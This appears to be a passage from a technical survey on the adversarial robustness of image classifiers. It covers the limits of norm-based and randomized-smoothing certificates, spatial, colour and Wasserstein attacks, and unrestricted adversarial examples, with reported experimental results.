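| A sharp edge moves by one pixel | 1.00 | 25.9 |

Gilmer and colleagues similarly note that moving a whole photograph by one pixel is a subtle change to people but a large one in any of these norms. Attackers can use such shifts, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) say in *Position* that norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover them.

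Changes of colour and texture can also be large in norm without looking wrong. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) measured how often people preferred an altered image, with 0.5 as the ideal score for an attacker. The score for pixel noise fell from 0.497 to 0.332 when the researchers raised the noise's average l-infinity size to about 0.35, to match their own attacks. The scores for their recolouring and texture attacks fell less, from 0.476 to 0.437 and from 0.433 to 0.406 respectively.

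### Why smoothing cannot give large l-infinity radii

Converting an l2 certificate to l-infinity divides the certified radius by 388 on these images. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give equally natural guarantees for other norms. Three papers posted in February 2020 proved that a reduction of this kind is almost unavoidable for l-infinity if the certificate relies only on how often the classifier predicts each class on noisy copies of the image.

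The problem arises even in a classifier that only adds up all the pixel values and compares the sum with a threshold. Suppose smoothing adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each of the 150,528 values. Most of the noise cancels out in the sum, so its standard deviation there is only 0.5 × 388 = 194. An attacker can brighten every value by 1/255, a change nobody could see. These changes all add up, so they raise the sum by 590, about three times the standard deviation of the noise.

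Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, use such a classifier to prove a general limit. They assume that the noise is independent for each of the d values, with the same symmetric, continuous distribution and standard deviation σ. The winning class has a probability p_A of at least one half, and the runner-up has p_B. No certificate that holds for every base classifier with these probabilities can then have an l-infinity radius above

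σ / (2√2 · √d) · ( 1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B ).

For σ = 0.5 and a vote of 99% to 1%, the limit is 2.3/255 on a 224 by 224 image. Gaussian noise achieves 0.76/255, so the best possible noise of this kind would at most triple the radius. Some alternatives are far worse, such as uniform noise between −b and b, for which the radius is below 2b/d however clear the vote. For other norms with p above 2, the factor √d in the general limit becomes d^(1/2 − 1/p), so the loss is smaller but still grows with image size.

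The problem arises even when the noise is not independent from pixel to pixel. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove that if a noise distribution guarantees a given l-infinity radius for all base classifiers, its variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the image's values. On a large enough image, that much noise obscures the picture. They conclude that certifying an l2 radius and dividing it by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do. On CIFAR-10, where √d is only 55, this procedure gave them the best certified accuracy of the time at an l-infinity radius of 2/255.

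*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) allows the noise to differ from one image to the next, requiring only that it leave some statistical difference between any two images at least a distance of 1 apart. The largest l-infinity radius still shrinks as 1/√d. The same theorem caps l1 and l2 radii at a constant, so they do not grow with image size.

A certificate could get around these theorems by using more information than the vote shares. Yang and colleagues mention a method by Dvijotham and others that collects more statistics about the base classifier, but it takes 100 times as long. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) found plenty of theory about the dimension problem but little work on solving it.

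The occasional claim that the limit also applies to l2 is misleading for Gaussian noise. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound on the l2 radius that contains the factor 5/√d. The bound's other factor is the radius of a ball that holds a certain share of the noise, and for Gaussian noise this grows roughly as σ√d. The √d terms cancel, leaving a limit of about 5σ for images of any size.

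### Balls that contain another class

A much larger l2 radius would cover the shifted edge. With 100,000 votes, smoothing cannot certify a radius above 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 6.8, almost seven times the range from black to white. But a certificate of that size would be undesirable even if obtaining it had no drawbacks. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, took an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch and replaced the bird with a pineapple. The change had an l2 norm of 19, smaller than that of moving the sharp edge by one pixel. Random noise with the same norm was imperceptible.

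An invariance-based adversarial example changes an image's true class, within the permitted distance, without changing the classifier's label, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple way to build a classifier that is vulnerable to such examples. Before an MNIST digit reaches the network, the classifier turns every pixel with a value above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Few small changes survive this step, so the classifier is very robust in the l-infinity norm. But an attacker can add grey strokes just below the threshold that turn a 1 into a 4 for any human reader, and the network still receives exactly the same image.

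Jacobsen's group also built an automated attack on MNIST that needs no information about the classifier. To alter an 8, for example, the attack searches training images of other digits for the closest match, perhaps a 3. During the search, it rotates these images by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, and shears and resizes them. For the l0 norm, it groups the pixels that differ substantially into clusters, tries every combination of clusters, and uses a generative model to select the combination that looks most like a real 3. Successful l0 attacks changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average. For the l-infinity norm, the attack moves every pixel towards the matched image by as much as the bound allows.

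The same five researchers extended this work in the 2020 paper. They asked 40 people to label 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. They counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor that kept the changes within the bound.

| Altered MNIST digits | Share for which people agreed on a new label |
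|---|---|
| Automated, l0 | 55% |
| Automated, l-infinity 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, l-infinity 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, l-infinity 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, l-infinity 0.4 | 88% |

Everybody gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so poor handwriting does not explain these results. At least a fifth of the digits have a different digit inside their norm ball at 0.3, the usual bound for MNIST.

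Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network trained with CROWN-IBP that had 87% certified accuracy at an l-infinity radius of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images at that bound, it gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the certificates, but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, about the same as random guessing. The proofs were correct, but the claim of 87% accuracy under attack was true only if every image in the ball had the same true label as the original.

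This failure would affect any classifier with the same guarantee. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives an image x a different true class. A classifier that keeps one label throughout a ball around x with a radius larger than ε*(x) gives that label to two images of different classes, so it mislabels at least one of them. A smaller ball avoids this problem but may leave out images that lie further away than ε*(x) and still show the original object, such as a photograph with a shifted edge. No radius avoids both problems unless every change that preserves the true class is smaller in the chosen norm than every change that alters it.

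A larger certified radius is therefore not always better. Cullen and colleagues point out that even when the predicted label is right, the nearest point where it changes may be an adversarial example or may lie on the true boundary between classes. Moving that point further away improves the classifier only in the first case.

The standard test does not detect the problem, because it uses the original label for every image in the ball. Training does not prevent it either, because the digits in MNIST are centred and straightened, so few images of different classes lie close together, and a network can fit them while ignoring differences that matter. For instance, the number of bright pixels should be of little use in deciding whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good predictor, even after changes of 0.4. Rotating and shifting digits during training brought the robust networks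 closer to human judgement, but those trained for large radii still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

### Does this happen at the usual radius on photographs?

MNIST is an extreme case because researchers have tested it with very large norm balls. Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments by Sharif and others in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. They also note that some defences aim for 32/255. Both values are well above the usual 8/255.

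Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined attacks limited to 8/255. Their best network, the one with 74% accuracy under attack, misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled these images and said whether they were confident. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had drawn a recognisable object of the wrong class.

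On average, people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly. If they had labelled every other image in the full set correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.5%. The researchers had separately measured how accuracy under attack improves with larger networks and more training data. Their formula levelled off at about 90%, even with unlimited computing power. The two estimates agree, which makes it more plausible that the remaining errors come from the images and not from the networks.

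The human estimate is rough because there were only three raters, all of whom knew the purpose of the study, and because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so some are hard to recognise even before an attack. The estimate also depends on which network is attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that on ImageNet, attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. A robust network does not react to meaningless noise, so an attack has to change something that people can see too.

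Even so, perfect certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is probably the wrong goal. A network that reached it would have to keep the original label on about 280 images in which most raters agreed on a different object. Today's certified networks reach 40% or less, so for most images the weakness of the proofs and networks matters more than the size of the ball. On ImageNet, published l2 radii go up to 3, far below the change of norm 19 that replaced the goldfinch. Smaller changes could be enough to replace the object in other photographs, especially if it covers only a few pixels.

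### Would a better distance help?

A distance that matched human perception could replace the norm. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested several candidates in a behavioural experiment on changes that people can only just notice. Under a distance that matched perception, all such changes would be about the same size, but their sizes varied considerably under every candidate, including the l3 norm, which came closest. The other candidates included SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and distances between a network's internal representations of the original and altered images.

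People agree with one another about which images look alike, so their judgments can be used to test a distance measure. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants each saw a source image with up to 20 altered versions and picked the five most similar to it. Their choices were consistent with one another but differed from the ranking by l1 norm.

LPIPS, a widely used perceptual distance, is partly learned from people. As *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains, it feeds both images through a neural network, normalises the activations (the numbers that the network computes along the way) and collects them in a long list φ(x). The distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their lists:

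d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖.

The original version of LPIPS also weights the activations to fit a large set of human similarity judgements. These distances correlate well with people's judgements, and some researchers train classifiers to resist any change with a small LPIPS distance.

An attacker, however, does not choose typical images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) noted that adversarial examples cast doubt on network-based distances. If an invisible change can move an image to a completely different place in the network's representation, distance in that representation does not match the difference a person sees. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports a 2018 finding by Sharif and colleagues that perceptual measures also cannot handle rotations and translations, the changes that norms handle worst.

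Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. They call such a distance aligned, meaning that every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of a different class. Given one example of each class, anyone with an aligned distance could label every new image correctly by choosing the class of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance, which is 0 if two images have the same label and 1 otherwise.

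The proof is sound, but the definition requires any two photographs of cats, however different, to be closer together than similar photographs of a cat and a dog. A certificate requires much less. The set it covers must contain no image of another class, but it can still be useful if it leaves out many images of the right one.

### Small balls as a minimum requirement

Jacobsen and colleagues still call norm-bounded robustness a useful benchmark, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that people cannot see a change whose norm is small enough. The usual defence of norm balls relies on this. If two images look identical and one clearly shows a cat, so does the other, and a classifier that gives them different labels is wrong about at least one. Stability over a small ball is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for a classifier to be right about every clear picture.

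The argument works only for clear pictures. Someone could turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog through a long series of changes, each too small to see. Any classifier that recognises both animals must switch labels somewhere in the series, between two images that look the same. Only a classifier that gives every image the same label could be stable around every possible image.

The ball must also be smaller for some images than for others. A change of 8/255 is harmless to most CIFAR-10 pictures but ruins some. A benchmark with one radius for all images will therefore be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the ruined images from the test, which raises their network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. A small enough radius would solve this problem without human raters, but it would make the test easier for every other image.

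Training a classifier to resist changes within a small radius can make it miss larger changes that alter what the picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks against attacks of different sizes and found that those trained for larger changes agreed less often with people on the altered digits. A network trained for changes of 0.2 resisted very few ordinary attacks at 0.3. Yet on digits that the researchers had turned into other digits with changes of 0.3 or more, it was wrong more often than a network with no defence.

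## What do rotations, warps and colour shifts do to norm-robust classifiers?

Moving a sharp edge in a photograph by one pixel puts the image outside every norm ball in the ImageNet results above. An attacker can search for such images by picking a transformation, such as a rotation or a change of hue, and looking for settings that make the classifier err, rather than choosing a separate change for every pixel. Researchers call the attack spatial if it moves pixels, and semantic if it alters a property such as colour or texture while the object stays the same. They have tried these attacks on many adversarially trained networks but on very few certified ones.

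### Rotations and translations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated each image about its centre by an angle θ and then shifted it by δu pixels horizontally and δv vertically. If the centre is the origin, a pixel at (u, v) moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

The attacker controlled only the rotation angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. The rotation could be up to 30 degrees in either direction, and each shift could be up to roughly 10% of the image's width, which was 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet. Black pixels filled the areas left empty when the image moved.

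These limits were meant to keep the altered image similar to the original. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) argue in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* that the tilted objects and black borders may still look unnatural. People would notice a 30-degree rotation, but they would rarely mistake the object for something else.

Engstrom's group compared four ways of choosing the three numbers. The simplest was a single random choice. The second tried ten random choices and kept the worst. The third followed the gradient of the loss for 200 steps, as projected gradient descent does with pixel values. The last tried every point on a grid of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, 775 combinations in all. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

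| Images and training | Unaltered | One random choice | Gradient search | Worst of ten | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, l-infinity adversarial | 98.7% | 88.0% | 81.2% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity adversarial | 80.2% | 58.3% | 33.2% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

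Adversarial training against l-infinity attacks gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts. On MNIST it made the network more vulnerable, mainly to shifts. When the grid contained only shifts, the ordinary network kept 89.8% accuracy and the adversarially trained one kept 34.1%. With rotations alone, both kept about 71%. The experiments did not include an l-infinity-trained network for ImageNet.

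On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search did no better against ordinary networks than a single random choice of angle and shift. Gradient search usually works well for pixel attacks, where Mądry and colleagues found that repeated searches ended at similarly high losses. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift and found many low peaks, with large flat regions on MNIST. A gradient search that starts near a low peak climbs it and stops. An attacker who can change thousands of pixels can usually find some way to keep increasing the loss, but often can't with only three parameters. Three parameters are few enough for a grid search, which is impossible with thousands of pixels. Even the grid can miss harmful settings between its points, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than measured.

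Grid search and trying ten random transformations work better here than gradient search, and they need only the network's predictions, not its parameters. A single random rotation and shift lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, and a carelessly held camera could produce a similar rotation and shift without any attacker.

A rotated image loses its corners, which might explain some of the errors. To check this, Engstrom's group put a black border around each image so that nothing would be cut off, and retrained the networks on these images. A grid search over rotations and shifts still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. When they combined rotations and shifts with l-infinity attacks, the total drop in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate drops.

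Training on the right transformations can help. For each training image, the researchers tried ten random combinations of rotation and translation and trained on the one with the highest loss. At test time, they also took a vote among the network's predictions on several randomly transformed copies of each image. Together these measures raised accuracy under the grid attack from 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10 but only from 31% to 56% on ImageNet, and neither provides a provable guarantee of robustness.

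### Smooth warps

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that moves each pixel separately, whereas a rotation moves all pixels according to one rule. The attack uses a displacement field, which assigns every pixel of the new image a pair of numbers (Δu, Δv). The pixel takes its value from the point of the original that lies Δu across and Δv down. That point usually falls between pixels, so the attack takes a weighted average of the four nearest. If the point lies 0.3 of the way from a pixel with brightness 0.2 to one with brightness 0.8, the new pixel's brightness is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38.

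Without any restriction, such a field could scramble the picture. The attack therefore minimises

L_adv + λ · L_flow,

where L_adv is the amount by which the attacker's target class trails the highest-scoring other class, and λ sets the weight of a smoothness penalty. For each pair of neighbouring pixels p and q, the penalty L_flow adds

√( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² ).

The penalty is large when neighbouring pixels move in different directions and zero when they move together, so shifting the whole image adds no penalty, however far it goes. The penalty preserves the object's shape, which people need to recognise it.

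In a test with 93 people, each saw an original image and its warped version side by side for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the warped version 47% of the time, close to the 50% that perfect realism would give. But the attack targeted an undefended ImageNet network, and fooling a robust one might require larger warps.

The warping attack succeeded at least 98.8% of the time against undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Against networks adversarially trained with projected gradient descent, it succeeded on 28% to 50% of MNIST images and 32% to 49% of CIFAR-10 images. Xiao and colleagues appear to have made the images for the undefended networks and then tested them on the defended ones. The pixel attacks in the same comparison fooled the defended CIFAR-10 networks at most 23% of the time, far less often than Mądry's attacks fooled a similar network when designed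 for it. Warps designed for the defended networks would probably succeed more often too.

*ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) limits each pixel's movement to 3 pixels instead of penalising roughness. At each step, the algorithm estimates how much a small displacement at each point would shift the scores towards a rival class. It does this by multiplying the effect of the pixel's value on the scores by the rate at which brightness changes there. Moving a pixel within an area of uniform brightness changes nothing, so the displacements concentrate at edges. The algorithm then blurs the displacement field so that neighbouring pixels move together, warps the image and repeats the process until the label changes.

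The warping attack ADef fooled two undefended ImageNet networks on about 99% of the images they had classified correctly. On average, the pixel that moved furthest moved only 0.6 pixels, but the largest change in any pixel value was about 0.2, or 50/255. Smoother warps were less effective, and blurring the displacement field over a width of 8 pixels instead of 1 reduced the success rate against one of the networks from 99% to 68%.

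Adversarially trained networks did surprisingly well against ADef. It fooled two MNIST networks trained on l-infinity attacks only 6.7% and 20.4% of the time, and two trained on ADef's own warps 54.2% and 45.1% of the time. This seems to contradict the grid results, in which shifts alone reduced an l-infinity-trained MNIST network to 34.1% accuracy. About half of the shifts on that grid are within ADef's 3-pixel limit. The two experiments used different networks, but a more likely explanation is that ADef follows gradients and missed harmful shifts that a grid would have found. Alaifari and colleagues want tests on adversarially trained ImageNet networks before drawing a firm conclusion.

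### Colour and texture

Hosseini and Poovendran leave every pixel in place and change its colour. They describe a colour by its hue (a position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue components). The attacker shifts the hue of every pixel by the same amount, shifts the saturation of every pixel by another amount, and keeps the value fixed. Adding one third to the hue of a pure red pixel, (1, 0, 0), makes it pure green, (0, 1, 0), so its red and green components each change by the full range.

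A colour shift changes every pixel in the same way, so it adds no speckle and preserves most outlines. Hosseini and Poovendran argue that people still recognise the object because they rely more on shape than on colour. The argument is weaker for classes that differ partly in colour, such as lemons and oranges.

The attack tries up to 1,000 random settings, beginning with small changes in saturation. It reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 93.6% to 5.7%, and that of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues from 87.3% to 8.4%. The adversarially trained network had kept 45.8% accuracy against pixel attacks. A single random change of hue fooled the ordinary network on more than 14% of images. Training on colour-shifted images raised accuracy under attack to 69.1% but reduced accuracy on clean images to 89.9%.

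A functional attack is more flexible. Laidlaw and Feizi's version, ReColorAdv, applies one function to all the colours in an image, so all pixels of the same colour change in the same way. It can make the reds darker and the blues lighter, for instance. This uniformity makes even a large change look natural. According to *Natural Color Fool* (2022), the attack works in the CIELUV colour space because distances between red, green and blue values do not match the differences people see. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) combined the recolouring with small pixel perturbations. The combination was stronger than either attack alone, even against adversarially trained networks, and hardly increased LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance.

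The two attacks in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* have no norm limit. The first, cAdv, uses a neural network trained to colour pictures from a few colour hints. The attacker adjusts the hints and their positions until the classifier mislabels the picture. The network tends to produce plausible colours, which helps keep the object recognisable. The second attack, tAdv, gives the object a texture from another image. A later method, described in *Natural Color Fool*, divides a photograph into regions and recolours each from a library of colours found in real scenes.

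Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested three of these colour attacks on a more robust ImageNet network. It had been the best of its architecture, ResNet-50, on a public ranking for l-infinity attacks of up to 4/255. The researchers used 2,966 photographs that it classified correctly, each showing a single object. They also asked people to rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real):

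| Attack | Success against the network | Mean rating, altered images | Mean rating, originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

The hue shift fooled the ImageNet network far less often than it had fooled an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which got about nine in ten of its previously correct images wrong. This may be because CIFAR-10 images have so few pixels that a network has to rely more on colour. But Natural Color Fool fooled the ImageNet network on almost every image, so resistance to the simplest colour attack did not predict resistance to a stronger one.

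The ratings came from 346 people, who also judged three attacks based on diffusion models. All six attacks failed the study's test of whether people would take the altered images for real ones. cAdv had done much better in the paper that introduced it. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that an attacker may have to make more obvious changes to fool a robust network. They did not ask whether the object was still recognisable. These attacks would be hard to use against a suspicious human reviewer, but their odd appearance may not matter where nobody checks the images.

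The same study used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large vision-language model, only to judge whether images had been modified. GPT-4o classified 89% to 95% of the colour-altered images as modified and 96% of the originals as real. The study did not test whether the recolouring would make GPT-4o misname the object.

### Moving brightness, and tests on certified networks

None of the experiments with rotations, warps or hue shifts described so far used a certified network. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, did use some, with an attack that treats brightness as a material to be moved around. They scale the image so that its pixel values add up to 1. If Π_ij is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j, and C_ij is the distance between them, the Wasserstein distance between two images is

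the minimum over all ways of turning one into the other of Σ Π_ij · C_ij.

A Wasserstein radius of 0.1 allows the attacker to move 10% of the image's brightness by one pixel, or 5% by two pixels. Shifting a whole MNIST digit by one pixel has a distance of exactly 1, because all of the brightness moves by one pixel and any change that moves the centre of mass that far has a distance of at least 1. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reports that the Wasserstein distance grows roughly in proportion to the size of common real-world changes, whereas the l2 norm does not.

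The set excludes some changes that are small in a norm. The total brightness must stay the same, so the attacker cannot brighten every pixel slightly. Turning a half-white, half-black picture slightly greyer is a small change in l-infinity but a large one here, because brightness has to move from one half to the other. The picture stays recognisable because the attacker can move only a little brightness, or move it only a short way. In the experiments, brightness also had to stay in its own colour channel and within a 5-by-5 block of pixels.

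Robustness to small pixel changes seemed to carry over to the Wasserstein attack, which is quite different. At a radius of 0.1, the attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%, while a network trained to be provably robust to l-infinity changes of 2/255 fell only from 66% to 61%. On MNIST, too, a network with l-infinity guarantees up to 0.1 withstood larger Wasserstein attacks than an ordinary network, although a large enough radius reduced its accuracy to zero.

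*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) casts doubt on this encouraging result. After each step, the attack has to return the image to the nearest point of the Wasserstein ball, and Wong and colleagues did this only approximately. When Wu and colleagues tested the approximation on random data, points that should have ended up at a distance of 0.5 ended up at 0.27 to 0.44, so the attack was not using the full radius. With an exact method, they reduced a CIFAR-10 network to 3.4% accuracy at a radius of only 0.005, where the older attack had left 65.6%. The certified network's 61% is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy at a radius of 0.1, and the true figure could be much lower. The network's l-infinity certificates don't rule this out, because moving brightness can change individual pixels by far more than 2/255.

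*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) reports the other test on certified networks, in which smooth changes of shading fooled classifiers protected by randomized smoothing. For rotations, warps and hue shifts, the nearest evidence comes from adversarially trained networks. It may not transfer well, since certified training and smoothing produce rather different classifiers. Randomized smoothing, for instance, classifies images under heavy noise, which hides fine detail and could make a classifier depend more on broad shapes and colours. That might help against small warps and hurt against changes of hue. Testing a grid of 775 rotations and translations would take little compute for a Lipschitz network, but a lot for a smoothed classifier.

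## What happens when the attacker may submit any image?

Rotations, warps and colour shifts all start from an existing photograph. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, did away with the original. Their attacker may submit any image, as long as people can tell what it shows. Such an attacker need not put stickers on a stop sign, for example, but could replace it with a new sign in a different size and font. An unrestricted adversarial example is any image x for which

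f(x) ≠ o(x),

where f(x) is the classifier's label and o(x) is the label that people give. Images that people cannot label do not count.

Under this definition, a classifier's ordinary mistakes are also unrestricted adversarial examples. One of the MNIST networks in the study classified 98.2% of clean test digits correctly, so the other 1.8% already met the definition without any attack. Only a perfect classifier has no such examples, so the practical question is how easily an attacker can produce more.

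### Searching a generative model

Song's group needed new images whose classes they knew. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The generator takes a list of random numbers z and a class y. When y is "3", each z gives a different handwritten 3.

The attack fixes the class and searches for a z whose image the classifier gets wrong. It minimises the sum of three penalties. The first is high until the classifier gives a wrong label. The second grows when z moves far from its random starting point, because otherwise the search might always end at the same image. The third grows when a separate classifier, trained together with the generator, stops recognising the image as a 3. Small changes to many entries of z can add up to a large change in the classifier's scores, just as small changes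 to many pixels can.

Five paid workers then labelled each image, with the option of answering that it showed no digit, and the majority vote decided the label. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority was right 99.6% of the time.

Two of the target networks had certificates for l-infinity changes of up to 0.1. For each network, the researchers generated 1,000 misclassified images of every digit. The table gives the share that people assigned to the intended class, along with results for three adversarially trained networks, one of which classified house numbers and another the gender of celebrities:

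| Network | Success of norm-bounded attacks | Generated images with the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certified by Raghunathan and others | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| MNIST, certified by Kolter and Wong | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers, adversarially trained | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Celebrity faces, adversarially trained | 20.5% | 91.1% |

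The first column gives a share of existing images, while the second gives a share of generated images that the classifier had already misclassified. The second column therefore mainly shows how reliably the generator draws the intended digit. For the digit 1, it often failed, and people accepted only 48% and 57% of the images made for the two certified networks. Still, the attack produced thousands of clear digits that certified networks misclassified.

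Song and colleagues point out that this does not break the certificates, which cover only small changes to existing MNIST digits. To extend a proof to new images, someone would have to define the set of allowed images mathematically, perhaps as the outputs of a generative model.

The certificates also did not help against images made for another network. The researchers took digits that had fooled the adversarially trained MNIST network, kept those that people had confirmed, and tested other networks on them. An undefended network with the same architecture classified 95.1% correctly, compared with 77.1% and 84.3% for the two certified networks. The certified networks had different architectures, so certified training may not be the reason they did worse.

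When people saw a generated digit next to a real MNIST digit, they picked out the fake 77% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They picked out pixel attacks 88% to 93% of the time when those attacks were strong enough to fool the certified networks about as often as the generated digits did.

### A contest for classifiers that never make confident mistakes

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a public contest with no restriction on how attackers made their images. For each image, a model had to answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It lost if it made a single confident mistake, either answering "bird" when every human judge saw a bicycle or the reverse. Images on which the judges disagreed did not count.

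Attackers would receive the model and its training code, and each team could submit up to ten images a day. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money. Defences had to classify at least 80% of a private set of clean images correctly, a rule meant to stop defenders from abstaining on everything.

Allowing a model to abstain makes the task easier than classifying every image correctly. A model could win by rejecting everything unusual, much as the detector of Zhang and colleagues rejects images with small margins. But rejecting only low-confidence images would not be enough, because networks often make blatant errors with high confidence. Also, 90 days without a mistake would not prove that the model could never make one.

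The organisers began with a warm-up against three known attacks, one using rotations and shifts and two using small pixel changes. According to the contest's page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, an undefended ImageNet network kept 92.2% accuracy under rotations and shifts when it could abstain on a fifth of the images. Engstrom and colleagues' grid search over rotations and shifts had cut a similar network's accuracy to 31.4% on the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes. The contest used only birds and bicycles, which look so different that tilting a picture rarely makes a network confuse them. The pixel attacks still reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 4% or less.

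In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% against all three attacks. The organisers wrote that they were checking it and preparing to launch the main contest. A copy of the page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates this notice to April 2020 and the last change to the code to September 2020. Good First Issue's listing *unrestricted adversarial examples*, updated in December 2025, gives the same date for the last change.

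The main contest apparently never opened. The perfect score is weak evidence of how the winning model would have done in it, because Brown and colleagues had expected many warm-up defences to fit the three known attacks and fail against others.

### Photographs that need no attack

An attacker who may submit any image does not always need an algorithm. Brown and colleagues list guess-and-check among the known attacks. The attacker tries pictures that seem likely to fool the classifier and keeps the ones that do.

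Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did this on a large scale in 2019 to build ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs. They kept only pictures that a standard ResNet-50 network got wrong. The pictures also fooled a different network, DenseNet-121, which scored about 2%. Models trained on far more pictures did much better. OpenAI's CLIP scored 77% in 2021, and Google's CoCa reached 90% in 2022. These scores don't show that the newer models would withstand a new search, because Hendrycks's group chose the pictures to fool an older network, and an attacker would look for pictures that fool the current one.

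Familiar objects in odd positions also cause errors. Michael Alcorn and colleagues rendered 3D models of objects such as school buses from many angles. The Inception-v3 network recognised the objects in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of all poses, and ResNet-50 also misclassified 99.4% of those. Some of the poses may be hard for people too. In 2024 Ollikka and colleagues found that people did better than newer networks when they had enough time to look. Of the large vision-language models in that study, all now out of date, only Google's Gemini 1.5 did well on unusual poses.

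### Steering a diffusion model

Song's generator produced images of digits and faces, while diffusion models can produce convincing photographs of almost anything. Diffusion models build each image by removing noise in many small steps, so an attacker can intervene at many points.

After each step, the attack slightly changes the unfinished image to push the classifier towards a wrong label. The remaining steps remove much of the change that looks like noise, but tend to keep what looks like natural image content. To alter an existing photograph, the attacker first runs the process backwards to find a noisy version from which the model would recreate the photograph, then runs it forwards again, adding the changes.

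AdvPP, an attack from 2024, treats this as sampling from a product of two quantities:

probability of an image ∝ (how strongly the classifier favours the wrong label) × (how well the image preserves the original content).

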